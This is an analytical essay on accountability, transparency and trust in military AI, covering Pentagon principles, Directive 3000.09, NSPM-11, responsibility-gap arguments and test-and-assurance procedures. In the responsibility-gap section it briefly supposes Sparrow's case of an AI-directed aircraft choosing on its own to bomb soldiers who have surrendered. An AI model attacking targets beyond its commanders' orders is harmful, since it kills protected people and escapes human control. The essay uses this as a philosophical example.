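# Accountability and transparency for AI in defence, and their effect on trust

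## Accountability, transparency and trust in defence AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in images, rank possible targets, plan operations, fly aircraft and draft documents. Governments have developed mechanisms to make that use accountable and transparent, such as test reports, contract terms, protected records, inquiries and outside audits. These mechanisms can affect how much soldiers trust an AI system's output and how much citizens trust the institutions that field the system. Either group can trust too much or too little.

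In a hypothetical but ordinary case, software scans drone video, marks a truck as a rocket launcher and sends its location to an analyst with a confidence score of 87 percent. The analyst looks at the frames, agrees and forwards the recommendation. A commander, who has the analyst's note and a map but not the video, approves a strike, and the next morning it turns out that the truck was carrying water.

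Before the strike, the analyst needed to know how often the software mistakes water trucks for launchers, and whether detections scored at 87 percent are right 87 times out of 100. The commander needed to know whether the analyst had judged the truck independently or had only confirmed what was on the screen. Afterwards, an investigator will want the video, the software version and the time at which each person acted. The people who may have to answer for the strike include the analyst, the commander, the officer who cleared the software for that region, the test team and the company that trained the model, and each can blame another. In the extreme case, no person seems fairly to blame for a harm caused by a machine, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

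According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the US Department of Defense (DOD, which has also used the name Department of War since 2025) set up Maven in 2017. Its purpose was to detect and identify objects in imagery and video and to direct analysts to unusual activity in near real time. By February 2026 DOD had reported 378 uses of AI across the department. The ones GAO examined included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

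Image analysis overlaps with decision support, in which software recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. *Trust by Design?* (Marijan, 2025) says armed forces have used such systems to assist targeting in Gaza and Ukraine, and cites press reports that some operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target, often only to confirm that the target was male. Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so outsiders cannot tell how typical those accounts are. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. AI also flies aircraft. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022) notes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called Air Combat Evolution that looks for ways to measure how far pilots trust AI in a dogfight.

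Much of the rest of defence AI is office work. Language models help staff to draft, summarise and program. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new Pentagon guidance on AI-assisted programming took effect in September 2026. In the introduction to *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), Schraagen also lists cyber defence, predictive maintenance, recruitment and training as uses, and expects AI to be mostly added to existing systems. That complicates any later inquiry into a failure, because the fault may lie in the connection between old equipment and new software.

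### What accountability means

People use the word "accountability" loosely, for anything from good management to punishment. Cranefield and Oren (2026) report in *Designing for Accountable Agents* that one review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations found 113 different conceptions of it. Bovens gives a narrower and more usable definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He was writing about the European Union, but his definition also works well in other settings. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation that must explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

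If any one of these parts is missing, the relation is no longer accountability. A commander who gives a briefing only when it suits has no obligation to explain. A press office that issues a statement and takes no questions is only making an announcement. The consequences can be informal, such as a damaged career, and they can be rewards. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Audit offices, for example, usually cannot enforce their findings, but a parliament that reads the findings can put pressure on a minister. Bovens insists only that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely providing information.

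Control is a broader idea than accountability. Rules of engagement, orders and an off switch all control conduct, but none of them requires anyone to explain a decision afterwards. Armed forces have a great deal of this control, and outsiders can easily mistake it for accountability.

Several forums would examine the water truck strike. The commander's superior would ask whether it followed orders, a military court whether it broke the law, an audit office whether the software was worth its price, and a legislature whether the minister should have fielded the software. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. The forums apply different standards and may reach different verdicts on the same conduct. They also face a problem of many hands when they look for somebody to question, because an organisation's conduct often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

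Bovens describes four ways to assign responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome. A forum can treat the whole organisation as the actor. It can start at the top and pass blame down the chain of command, as is usual in public bodies. It can hold every member liable for everything, though this suits few bodies other than small cabinets. Or it can judge each person by what that person contributed. Bovens considers this last approach the most morally adequate. It also needs the most information, because a forum cannot divide responsibility fairly between an analyst and a commander without knowing what each of them saw.

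### Transparency, and to whom

Transparency is access to information about how a system works, how it performed in tests, or how people used it. Bovens considers it a prerequisite for accountability but not a substitute, because publishing information does not by itself lead any particular forum to examine the matter. A ministry can also be open with one group and closed to another, and the water-truck case has at least six possible audiences.

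| Audience | What it would need to know | What it could do with the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (the analyst) | Error rates for this kind of object and terrain; the frames behind the detection | Accept, check or reject the recommendation |
| Commander | Test results for this use; how the analyst checked | Approve, delay or refuse; restrict the system |
| Investigator | The audit log: a protected record of inputs, outputs, versions and human actions | Reconstruct the event and apportion responsibility |
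| Auditor | Contracts, test evidence and incident records across many strikes | Find patterns and recommend changes |
| Public | Policy, civilian harm, the results of inquiries | Vote, campaign, demand an inquiry |
| Other states | Doctrine, limits on autonomy, notice of accidents | Avoid mistaking a malfunction for an attack |

The entry on other states is the least familiar. Marijan gives the example of a classification error that sends an autonomous drone outside its zone, which an adversary mistakes for the start of a wider attack. She therefore separates trust in a system from trust between states, meaning the expectation that another government will use AI predictably and keep its commitments. A test report that reassures a pilot may not reassure a rival government, which will never see it if the owner keeps it secret.

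Information can also reach the right people in a form they cannot use. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, a paper on civilian AI, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) point out that a technical explanation may satisfy a regulator and still be unintelligible or irrelevant to the people the system affects. Similarly, an analyst with 20 seconds to read a long test report may be unable to use it.

### Trust and reliance

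Trust is a willingness to depend on a person, system or institution when the outcome is uncertain. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard account of trust in machines, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. People's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, and that trust shapes their intention to rely on it, but they act on the intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may leave a trusted tool off because it takes too long to start, or accept the output of a distrusted one because they are overloaded or unsure of their own skill. Counting how often analysts accept recommendations therefore measures reliance and provides weak evidence of trust.

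Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. With overtrust people misuse the machine: the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. With distrust people give up real benefits, as did the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. (Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, belongs on the side of overtrust.)

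Lee and See add two finer measures. Suppose the truck-finding software is right 19 times in 20 over open desert and 12 times in 20 over a town. An analyst who trusts it almost equally in both places has poor *resolution*. *Specificity* is how far trust distinguishes between parts of the system and between conditions. It is low in an analyst who trusts "the system" as a whole, and high in one who trusts its vehicle detector by day but trusts it less at dusk. A single average trust score, such as a questionnaire might yield, would measure neither.

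General wariness of automation does not ensure that people notice its failures. In one experiment that Lee and See report, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7 percent for low scorers. Lee and See call the result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

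People adjust their trust in an AI system according to its performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust that rests on only one of these is fragile. For example, an analyst who knows only that a system has a good track record has little basis for judging whether it will stay reliable when the enemy changes its trucks.

### Trustworthiness or adoption

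People need evidence to calibrate their trust, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that disclosure alone provides it. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, she argues that trust matters because guarantees are always incomplete; where we have proof, we don't need trust. To place trust well, people have to trace specific claims to specific sources and run some checks on them. Mass disclosure may make this harder. It can bury the checkable facts in unsorted material, and officials who know that everything they write will become public may write blandly or massage the truth. O'Neill sees deception as the enemy of trust, and argues that secrecy only sometimes serves deception. She wants "intelligent accountability" instead of ever more reporting, with people explaining their work to independent judges who have the time and experience to assess it.

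O'Neill returned to the subject ten years later in *A Point of View*. She calls it perverse to treat trust as more basic than trustworthiness, and proposes asking how to make trustworthiness easier to judge instead of how to restore trust.

O'Neill observes that reported trust fell as openness grew, yet she also holds that polls are poor evidence of whom people really trust. If so, they are also poor evidence that transparency failed. Her scepticism is still useful in reading a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, cited by Marijan, which found 54 percent wary of trusting AI. That category includes both spelling checkers and targeting software, so a sensible answer would depend on the system and its use. O'Neill also warns that people's actions show little about trust when they have no choice. That applies to an analyst ordered to use a program, and to citizens, who cannot opt out of their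 country's defence.

Balis and O'Neill (Paul O'Neill, not the philosopher) start from the premise that armed forces need trust among operators, commanders, political leaders and the public to adopt AI effectively. Their paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, builds on an earlier report by QinetiQ, a company that works mainly in defence and security. They argue that commanders need to trust a system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs, and also the organisation around it, which they consider the hardest part. DOD's 2022 plan for "Responsible AI", as GAO summarises it, was similarly to foster trust in order to overcome hesitancy and so speed adoption.

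When trust is low, those who aim for adoption will see hesitancy as an obstacle, but on Onora O'Neill's view it may be a correct judgement. Amugongo and colleagues also describe mistrust as a legitimate response where people have experienced surveillance or discrimination. Balis and O'Neill come closer to this view when they ask for an "appropriate" level of trust and for commanders who can challenge their artificial teammates. But they assume, without demonstrating, that adoption depends on trust. Soldiers can follow an order to use equipment they distrust, so an armed force can adopt a system without their trust, at least for a while. Balis and O'Neill also record a more radical objection from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who holds that nobody needs to trust an AI, because engineers can build it so that humans answer for its failures.

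### The Pentagon's principles and the chain behind them

The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for combat and non-combat uses of AI in February 2020, after 15 months of work by an advisory body, the Defense Innovation Board. *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) gives their wording. "Responsible" means that personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. "Equitable" means that the department takes deliberate steps against unintended bias. "Reliable" calls for each system to have well-defined uses and to be tested and assured within them throughout its life.

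"Traceable" is the principle closest to transparency. Relevant personnel must have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes and operational methods", and the methods, data sources and design documents must be open to audit. The principle is aimed mostly at an internal audience and makes no commitment to the public or to other states. It also does not explicitly require a record of what a particular analyst did with a particular output.

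A "governable" system must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate it when it behaves in unintended ways. In Bovens's terms, this is control. It helps only if somebody notices the fault in time, which is hard when a mislabelled water truck looks like any other detection on the screen.

The five principles state that people remain responsible, but none specifies a forum to which those people must explain themselves or what consequences may follow, so the principles work best as standards that some other body could apply. Their force in practice is uncertain. The department reaffirmed them in 2021, but in January 2026 a new strategy put speed first and, as GAO reports, redefined Responsible AI as the use of models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible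 AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a news story on the same GAO review, reports that Pentagon projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

Such principles depend on a chain of cause and effect. A mechanism, such as a test or an inquiry, has to produce information or a consequence that improves somebody's conduct or judgement. The improvement then has to be visible enough for people to adjust their trust to it, so that the trust is warranted. Cranefield and Oren collect support for several of these links: the prospect of sanctions motivates better work, public accounts teach others what is expected of them, and better performance raises trust. Most of this support comes from research on civilian human organisations. They also relay a warning that people who expect to answer for their actions grow cautious about change and avoid risk. At a targeting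 desk, that caution could lead one analyst to reject sound recommendations for fear of an inquiry, and another to accept every recommendation because agreeing with the software is easier to defend than overruling it.

This process can fail at any step. An investigator may find the log incomplete, or may establish exactly why the software misread the truck, but the analysts on the next shift never hear about it. Even when every step works, trust may well fall. If the inquiry finds that the software often misreads trucks in towns, analysts who cover towns should rely on it less than before.

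## Who answers for a decision made with AI

A court, a superior or a legislature must first decide whom to question about the water-truck strike. Defence ministries try to decide this in advance by writing duties into policy. Some philosophers doubt that responsibility can always be assigned fairly, because a machine that learns may do harm that nobody could foresee or prevent.

### The responsibility gap

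Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), a philosophy paper about learning machines of all kinds. Robert Sparrow brought a version of it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their combined argument runs like this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A machine that learns can act in ways that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or prevent.
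3. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
4. So for some harms there is nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.
5. A just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths in it.
6. So it is wrong to fight with weapons whose killings may fall into this gap.

Matthias stops at step 4 and leaves society to choose between doing without such machines and living with the gap. Steps 5 and 6 come from Sparrow, who imagines an AI-directed aircraft deliberately bombing soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. Its programmers may have warned the buyer that it could make such choices, and the commander who sent it out never ordered that attack. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame either, and pointless to punish a machine that cannot suffer.

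Responsibility for a harm depends largely on what counts as foreseeing it. If the test team knew that the software was wrong 8 times in 20 over towns, whoever cleared it for towns took a known risk, even though nobody could have known that it would misread this truck on this morning. Similarly, an artillery officer answers for firing close to houses, though nobody can predict where each shell will land. Sparrow considers such comparisons and thinks they weaken the more the weapon's own choices, rather than the order, determine what it attacks. That seems right for the machine he imagines but less convincing for an image classifier, whose errors a test team can count. Agentic systems that plan their own steps are closer to Sparrow's case, since nobody can list in advance all the ways they might go wrong.

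Step 5 is also open to doubt. If a fin snaps on a well-made bomb and the bomb veers off course, people may die without anyone being at fault, yet few would conclude that bombs of that type are impermissible. Sparrow could answer that a fin does not select targets. Even so, the example suggests that a death for which no one is at fault is not enough to make a weapon impermissible, and that the argument needs a further reason to treat a machine's choice of target differently from a mechanical failure.

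Strictly speaking, the water-truck strike falls outside Sparrow's argument because a person approved it. The difficulty here is more ordinary. Several people could be blamed, but each lacked either the knowledge or the authority to prevent the mistake.

### Command, state and design

Military law has long made commanders answer for their subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures against them. This doctrine applies poorly to machines because it presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, and software cannot commit one. An analyst who made an honest mistake while using the software has not committed one either.

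The commander's own conduct is a better place to look. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A commander who approved the strike on the strength of a short note, when the video was a phone call away, may have failed in that duty. (The United States has ratified neither treaty, but its own military law punishes dereliction of duty, including dereliction through neglect.)

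In both kinds of case, the commander's responsibility depends heavily on what the commander knew. A commander might reasonably attribute one misread truck to bad luck, but after five has reason to suspect the software, provided somebody reported the first four. The knowledge requirement protects commanders from blame for faults that others hid from them, but it also lets them benefit from not knowing. The words "should have known" limit that benefit, because declining to ask does not by itself excuse a commander. They do not help much where no reporting channel exists and nobody expected the commander to build one.

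A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no guilty individual is identified. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a country's armed forces counts as the conduct of the state, which must make good the injury if that conduct broke an international obligation. A state therefore cannot excuse itself by blaming its software. But there must still be a breach, and a strike on a water truck after reasonable checks may not be one. In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should answer for serious violations by autonomous weapons even where no person acted wilfully. That would help victims only if they had somewhere to bring a claim. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that accept its jurisdiction, so the truck driver's family could not sue there. Paying compensation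 may also do little to change how a state's forces choose targets.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven instead treat the gap as something designers can prevent, and set two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the commander is striking launchers because they threaten a town, a detector that reacts to any long vehicle with a tank on the back does not track that reason. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person accountable for those effects.

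This account requires more than an off switch or a person at a screen. An analyst who presses "approve" without understanding the detector does not satisfy the tracing condition. The account also explains why a human decision at the last moment may matter less than a good decision about where to use the system. Its weakness is verification, because somebody has to show that the software tracks the right reasons in places where nobody has tried it, and an update may invalidate that evidence. An engineer who understands the model perfectly but has no say over which town it watches could also satisfy the tracing condition.

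### Blame and the nearest operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more worried that the wrong person would take the blame than that nobody would. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, she argued, absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

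Her cases come from civilian life. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator light led operators to think that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude had to take over in a confusing situation. Much of the public account of both accidents focused on human error. The operators and pilots did make errors, but they made them in conditions that other people had designed.

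These few selected cases cannot show how often blame is misplaced, but the mechanism they describe could easily operate at a targeting desk, where the analyst's click may be the most visible human act in the sequence. If an organisation keeps a "human in the loop" mainly so that somebody will have approved each strike, that person becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failures whether or not the organisation intended this.

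There is still a case for holding operators accountable for some things. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports an experiment in which volunteers did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors than the others. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have this effect. However, the participants had instruments they could use to check the aid, and accountability gave them a reason to do so. Accountability might only make an analyst with 20 seconds and no second source more anxious.

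### What each person could know

A fair division of responsibility has to follow the software from the people who made it to the people who used it.

| Who | What they can know | What they can control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The training data and the model's general weaknesses; often not where it will serve | Design, training, warnings to the buyer |
| Integrator, who builds the model into a military system | How sensor, model and display work together | Alert thresholds; what the screen shows or leaves out |
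| Tester | Error rates in the conditions of the test | The content of the test report; usually not the decision to field |
| Commander | The mission, the area and any errors that staff have reported | Where to use the software; whether to strike |
| Operator | The images on the screen and any other source within reach | Whether to accept, check or reject one recommendation |

The people near the top of the table have the most technical knowledge, while those near the bottom have most of the authority over a particular strike. Developers sometimes state their systems' limits openly. During a contract dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the leading models of the time were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous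 Weapon Systems*. The same report notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such model inside an autonomous weapon. Such a warning helps a buyer decide what to build, but it would not help an analyst decide about one truck.

The integrator gets little attention in public debate but makes some of the most consequential choices, such as where to set the alert threshold. A low threshold catches more launchers but also mistakenly flags more water trucks. If the number of alerts leaves the analyst only 20 seconds for each, the integrator has helped to decide how carefully the analyst can check them.

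Information can also get lost as it passes from one person to the next. Suppose the testers used desert footage and said so clearly, but deep in a long report. An officer then cut the report to one page, which gave an average accuracy figure but left out the warning about the footage. The commander saw only that page and moved the software to a town. Everyone acted on true information. An investigator who started with the analyst would have to work back past the commander to the summary to find where the warning was lost.

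### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American attempt to assign these duties for weapons. It replaced a version from 2012. The directive requires some types of weapon to pass two reviews by senior officials, but it doesn't prohibit any type. People often mistake it for a ban on autonomous weapons, and an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that some people inside the department do too.

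A weapon's sponsors first look at how it chooses targets to determine whether it needs review. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but "any tank of this model" is not, so a missile sent to find and hit any such tank within an area would be autonomous.

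Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or mass attacks, if they engage equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again against equipment only;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as some kinds of electronic attack do.

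Exempt weapons must still undergo testing and legal review, and the acquisition rules must require officials to document why an exemption applies. Crewed aircraft count as equipment under the second exemption, and defensive systems of this general kind have killed friendly forces. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

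The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff carry out the first review of any non-exempt weapon before formal development. They must verify, among other things, that the design keeps engagements within the time and area commanders intend, that it accounts for risks to non-targets, and that testing plans are adequate. If the weapon cannot stay within the intended time and area, it must stop the engagement or seek further input from an operator.

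The second review comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research chief's place among the reviewers. Plans were enough for the first review, but the reviewers must now verify that tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions, that engineers can reprogram the system quickly when it misbehaves, that operators can understand its controls, and that somebody will monitor changes in its environment, data and use. A working group of officials, lawyers and testers supports both reviews. An approved weapon must go through both again if changes in its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval.

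Any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the whole procedure in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause sets no time limit and does not define urgency. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI legislation, lists a measure that would require the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons and the expected duration.

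The procedure has strengths as a way to assign responsibility. It identifies a small group of officials, lists what they must verify and requires the evidence to reach them before they decide. After a failure, an inquiry could ask each of them what they saw. But outsiders can hardly tell whether the procedure works. The Lawfare article cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was then known to have gone through senior review, and found no evidence that this had since changed. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has shared little about how it applies the directive.

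The policy also covers less than its reputation suggests. It does not apply to the CIA, as the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out, or to cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. The truck-finding software might fall outside it as an analysis tool. If the department treated the software as part of a weapon, that weapon would probably be semi-autonomous, because a person selects the target, and so exempt from senior review. The people at the targeting desk would then have no decision from senior reviewers to rely on.

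### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must let its commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity from 2012, and the Arms Control Association makes the same complaint.

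One argument for the vagueness is that no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and situation, as the US government argued in a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. When a ship's gun has seconds to stop a missile, a person has no time to approve each shot, so the crew has to exercise judgement earlier, when it decides to switch the gun on. The directive allows this because it refers to judgement over the *use of force* and does not require a person to approve every engagement.

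But a standard that suits designers may be of little use to an investigator. If a commander spends 20 seconds on each target, nobody can show from the standard's wording alone that this is too little. The senior reviews could record what level of judgement was appropriate for a particular weapon, and why, so that an inquiry could compare the record with what happened. Exempt weapons would have no such review.

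### The 2026 memorandum and the missing update

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of it every year after that. A search in early December found neither a revised directive nor any report of one. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a 2 December article about the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons, does not mention a revision either. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a text without publicising it. Either way, the public does not know what has changed, if anything, and the 2023 version is the latest one publicly available.

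People outside the department have proposed different revisions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from a Washington think tank, argues for treating the software "kill chain", which runs from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring the truck-finding software under the directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks to American troops, and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that the United States could lose access to bases abroad after an accident, which would give adversaries a reason to provoke one. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has since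 approved its own rules.

NSPM-11 has four "pillars", the last of which is accountability. It bars national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and requires them to respect civil liberties and privacy law. Commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting these obligations at every level of command.

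The obligations in this pillar mostly concern the rights of people at home. The pillar doesn't specifically address mistaken strikes abroad, though a separate pillar on assurance requires systems to be reliable, controllable and lawful. In Bovens's terms, the memorandum names the actors but not the forum that will question the commanders, which leaves that role to the chain of command. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, which is usual for a presidential memorandum but rules out one possible forum.

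The White House considers the chain of command sufficient. It argues that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors pressed ahead with little regard for human oversight. It also says that the military is among the most trusted institutions in American life, and that this trust is "rooted in an unbroken chain of command and accountability". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents faster adoption and clear lines of accountability as compatible aims. They may be, since a short chain with one clear decision-maker can be easier to question than a dozen committees. But the memorandum offers no evidence that the public trusts the military because of its accountability, and trust in the armed forces as a whole is a poor guide to whether a particular detector deserves trust.

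The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, took the opposite view four days later. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to rights without telling agencies how to protect them. NSPM-11 repealed a Biden-era memorandum whose accompanying framework had prohibited some uses of AI, marked others as high-impact and set minimum practices for managing their risks. EPIC also objects to the wording about the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also extend to noncitizens in the country.

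EPIC is right that the memorandum's text contains no replacement for the old framework. But the memorandum did order a classified annex and, on the same 90-day schedule, a new governance policy for AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. Whether its accountability is more than a statement depends largely on those documents. The old framework at least specified which uses needed extra scrutiny, so a later inquiry could hold an official to that standard.

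According to Vincent, the Pentagon intends its new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027, under a four-star officer and with "service-like authorities". Under the 2023 directive, the military services design and test weapons and certify that operators have had proper training, while combatant commanders must ensure that the weapons are used only in ways the tests and approvals cover. A command with both sets of duties would have fewer handovers at which a warning could get lost, but it would also be judging weapons that it was in a hurry to use.

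### Naming someone in advance

Australia and Britain have gone further than the United States towards naming the person responsible. Australia's 2026 policy on defence AI requires a named Accountable Officer. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936* (2024), a rulebook on dependable AI, requires defence organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee how they apply the ministry's ethical principles. The American directive assigns duties to posts, such as the under secretary for policy, and requires the holders of three posts to sign each approval. Naming a single officer avoids the risk that each signatory assumes another checked the tests, and it shows an investigator where to begin.

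Naming a senior officer as responsible for an AI system does not ensure that the officer understands the system or has authority over its use. An officer responsible for dozens of systems will depend on summaries, and could approve the truck-finding software without learning that its testers had never flown it over a town. If the officer can advise against using the software but a commander can go ahead anyway, the officer is a more senior version of Elish's crumple zone, blamed for a decision they could not control. Officers also change posts every few years, while software may stay in service for longer, with updates that its original approver never saw.

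Separating the duty to explain a decision from blame for it eases much of the difficulty. The responsibility gap concerns blame, which depends on whether anyone could have foreseen and prevented the harm. Accountability in Bovens's sense begins with an obligation to explain, and it is fair to place that obligation on a named officer even when the officer could not have prevented the strike. The officer can be required to find out what happened and say who knew what. Blame should then depend on what each person knew and could do. To make that possible, the officer needs access to the test results and error reports before the software goes into use, and the power to restrict or suspend it, or at least to record an objection. If the officer had asked for tests over towns and a superior had refused, the inquiry would turn next to the superior.

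## Testing and certification before use

Before a system enters service, most of what anyone knows about it comes from testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Commanders and operators need this evidence to calibrate their trust because they have no experience with the system yet. For example, an officer has good reason to keep truck-finding software away from towns only if somebody has tested it over towns.

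### From test results to permission

Procedures vary between countries and between kinds of equipment, but most follow roughly this order:

1. Define the operating conditions. Engineers write down the sensors, altitudes, weather, terrain and objects that the system has to cope with, which civil aviation calls the operational design domain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), suggests that regulators also ask what nobody should use the system for.
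2. Set requirements that a test can check. "Accurate" is too vague. "Labels fewer than 1 in 100 water trucks as launchers, in daylight over open ground" will do.
3. Test. Developers usually begin with stored images and simulations. Operational testers then give the system to ordinary crews in realistic conditions, where problems with displays, workload and radio links tend to show up.
4. Argue the case. Somebody has to explain why the results justify this particular use. An assurance case is a structured argument of this kind, backed by evidence.
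5. Approve, restrict or refuse. An official accepts the remaining risk, perhaps with a limit such as "open desert only".
6. Retest after changes. A new model version, camera, region or enemy tactic can make the old results irrelevant.

Permission therefore covers one version of a system in one use. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from Britain's defence research laboratory, Boardman and McNeish also call for reassessment when separate systems join a larger one. The truck detector and the map display might each pass their own tests but fail together, for instance if the display rounds off the detector's precise coordinates.

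How much test evidence a system needs depends on what people will do with its output. EASA proposes that a software tool used in aviation may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but that it does need qualification if people rely on the output unchecked. The same reasoning would apply to a targeting desk. An analyst with ten minutes and a second source can make up for a mediocre detector, but one with 20 seconds and no second source has to rely mostly on the detector, so the test evidence has to be much stronger.

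### An assurance case for aircraft recognition

Suppose an air-defence battery wants software that recognises aircraft in camera images and shows their type to the crew, who decide whether to fire. The worst error would be to label a friendly aircraft "hostile". The supplier's main claim is that the model is acceptable as an aid for trained crews identifying 12 listed aircraft types in one region, in daylight, with visibility above five kilometres. This claim depends on several smaller ones.

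| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is strict enough: a false "hostile" label in fewer than 1 in 100 encounters with friendly aircraft | Hazard analysis; advice from crews | The battery may see so many friendly aircraft that 1 in 100 is far too often |
| The test images resemble what the battery will see | Comparison with recorded flights in the region | Few images show friendly aircraft with external fuel tanks |
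| The model meets the requirement | 300 encounters new to the developer, with no false "hostile" label | The testers counted several frames of one flight as separate encounters |
| Crews catch the remaining errors | Crew trials with deliberately wrong labels | Crews had more time in the trials than they would have in an attack |
| The system gives a warning outside its conditions | Tests in fog, at dusk and with unlisted aircraft | The model confidently gives an unlisted aircraft a listed type |
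| The battery uses the version that passed | Version records; rules for retesting | The supplier sends an update overnight |

The third column is the most useful to a reviewer. If the battery is near a friendly airfield and tracks 500 friendly aircraft a week, an error rate of 1 percent would mean that five are wrongly labelled hostile. Crews who catch nine in ten of these errors would still miss one every two weeks. A sensible reviewer would reject the case as it stands, or might approve the model only for marking aircraft as friendly. That use would need its own tests, because the dangerous error would then be labelling an attacker as friendly.

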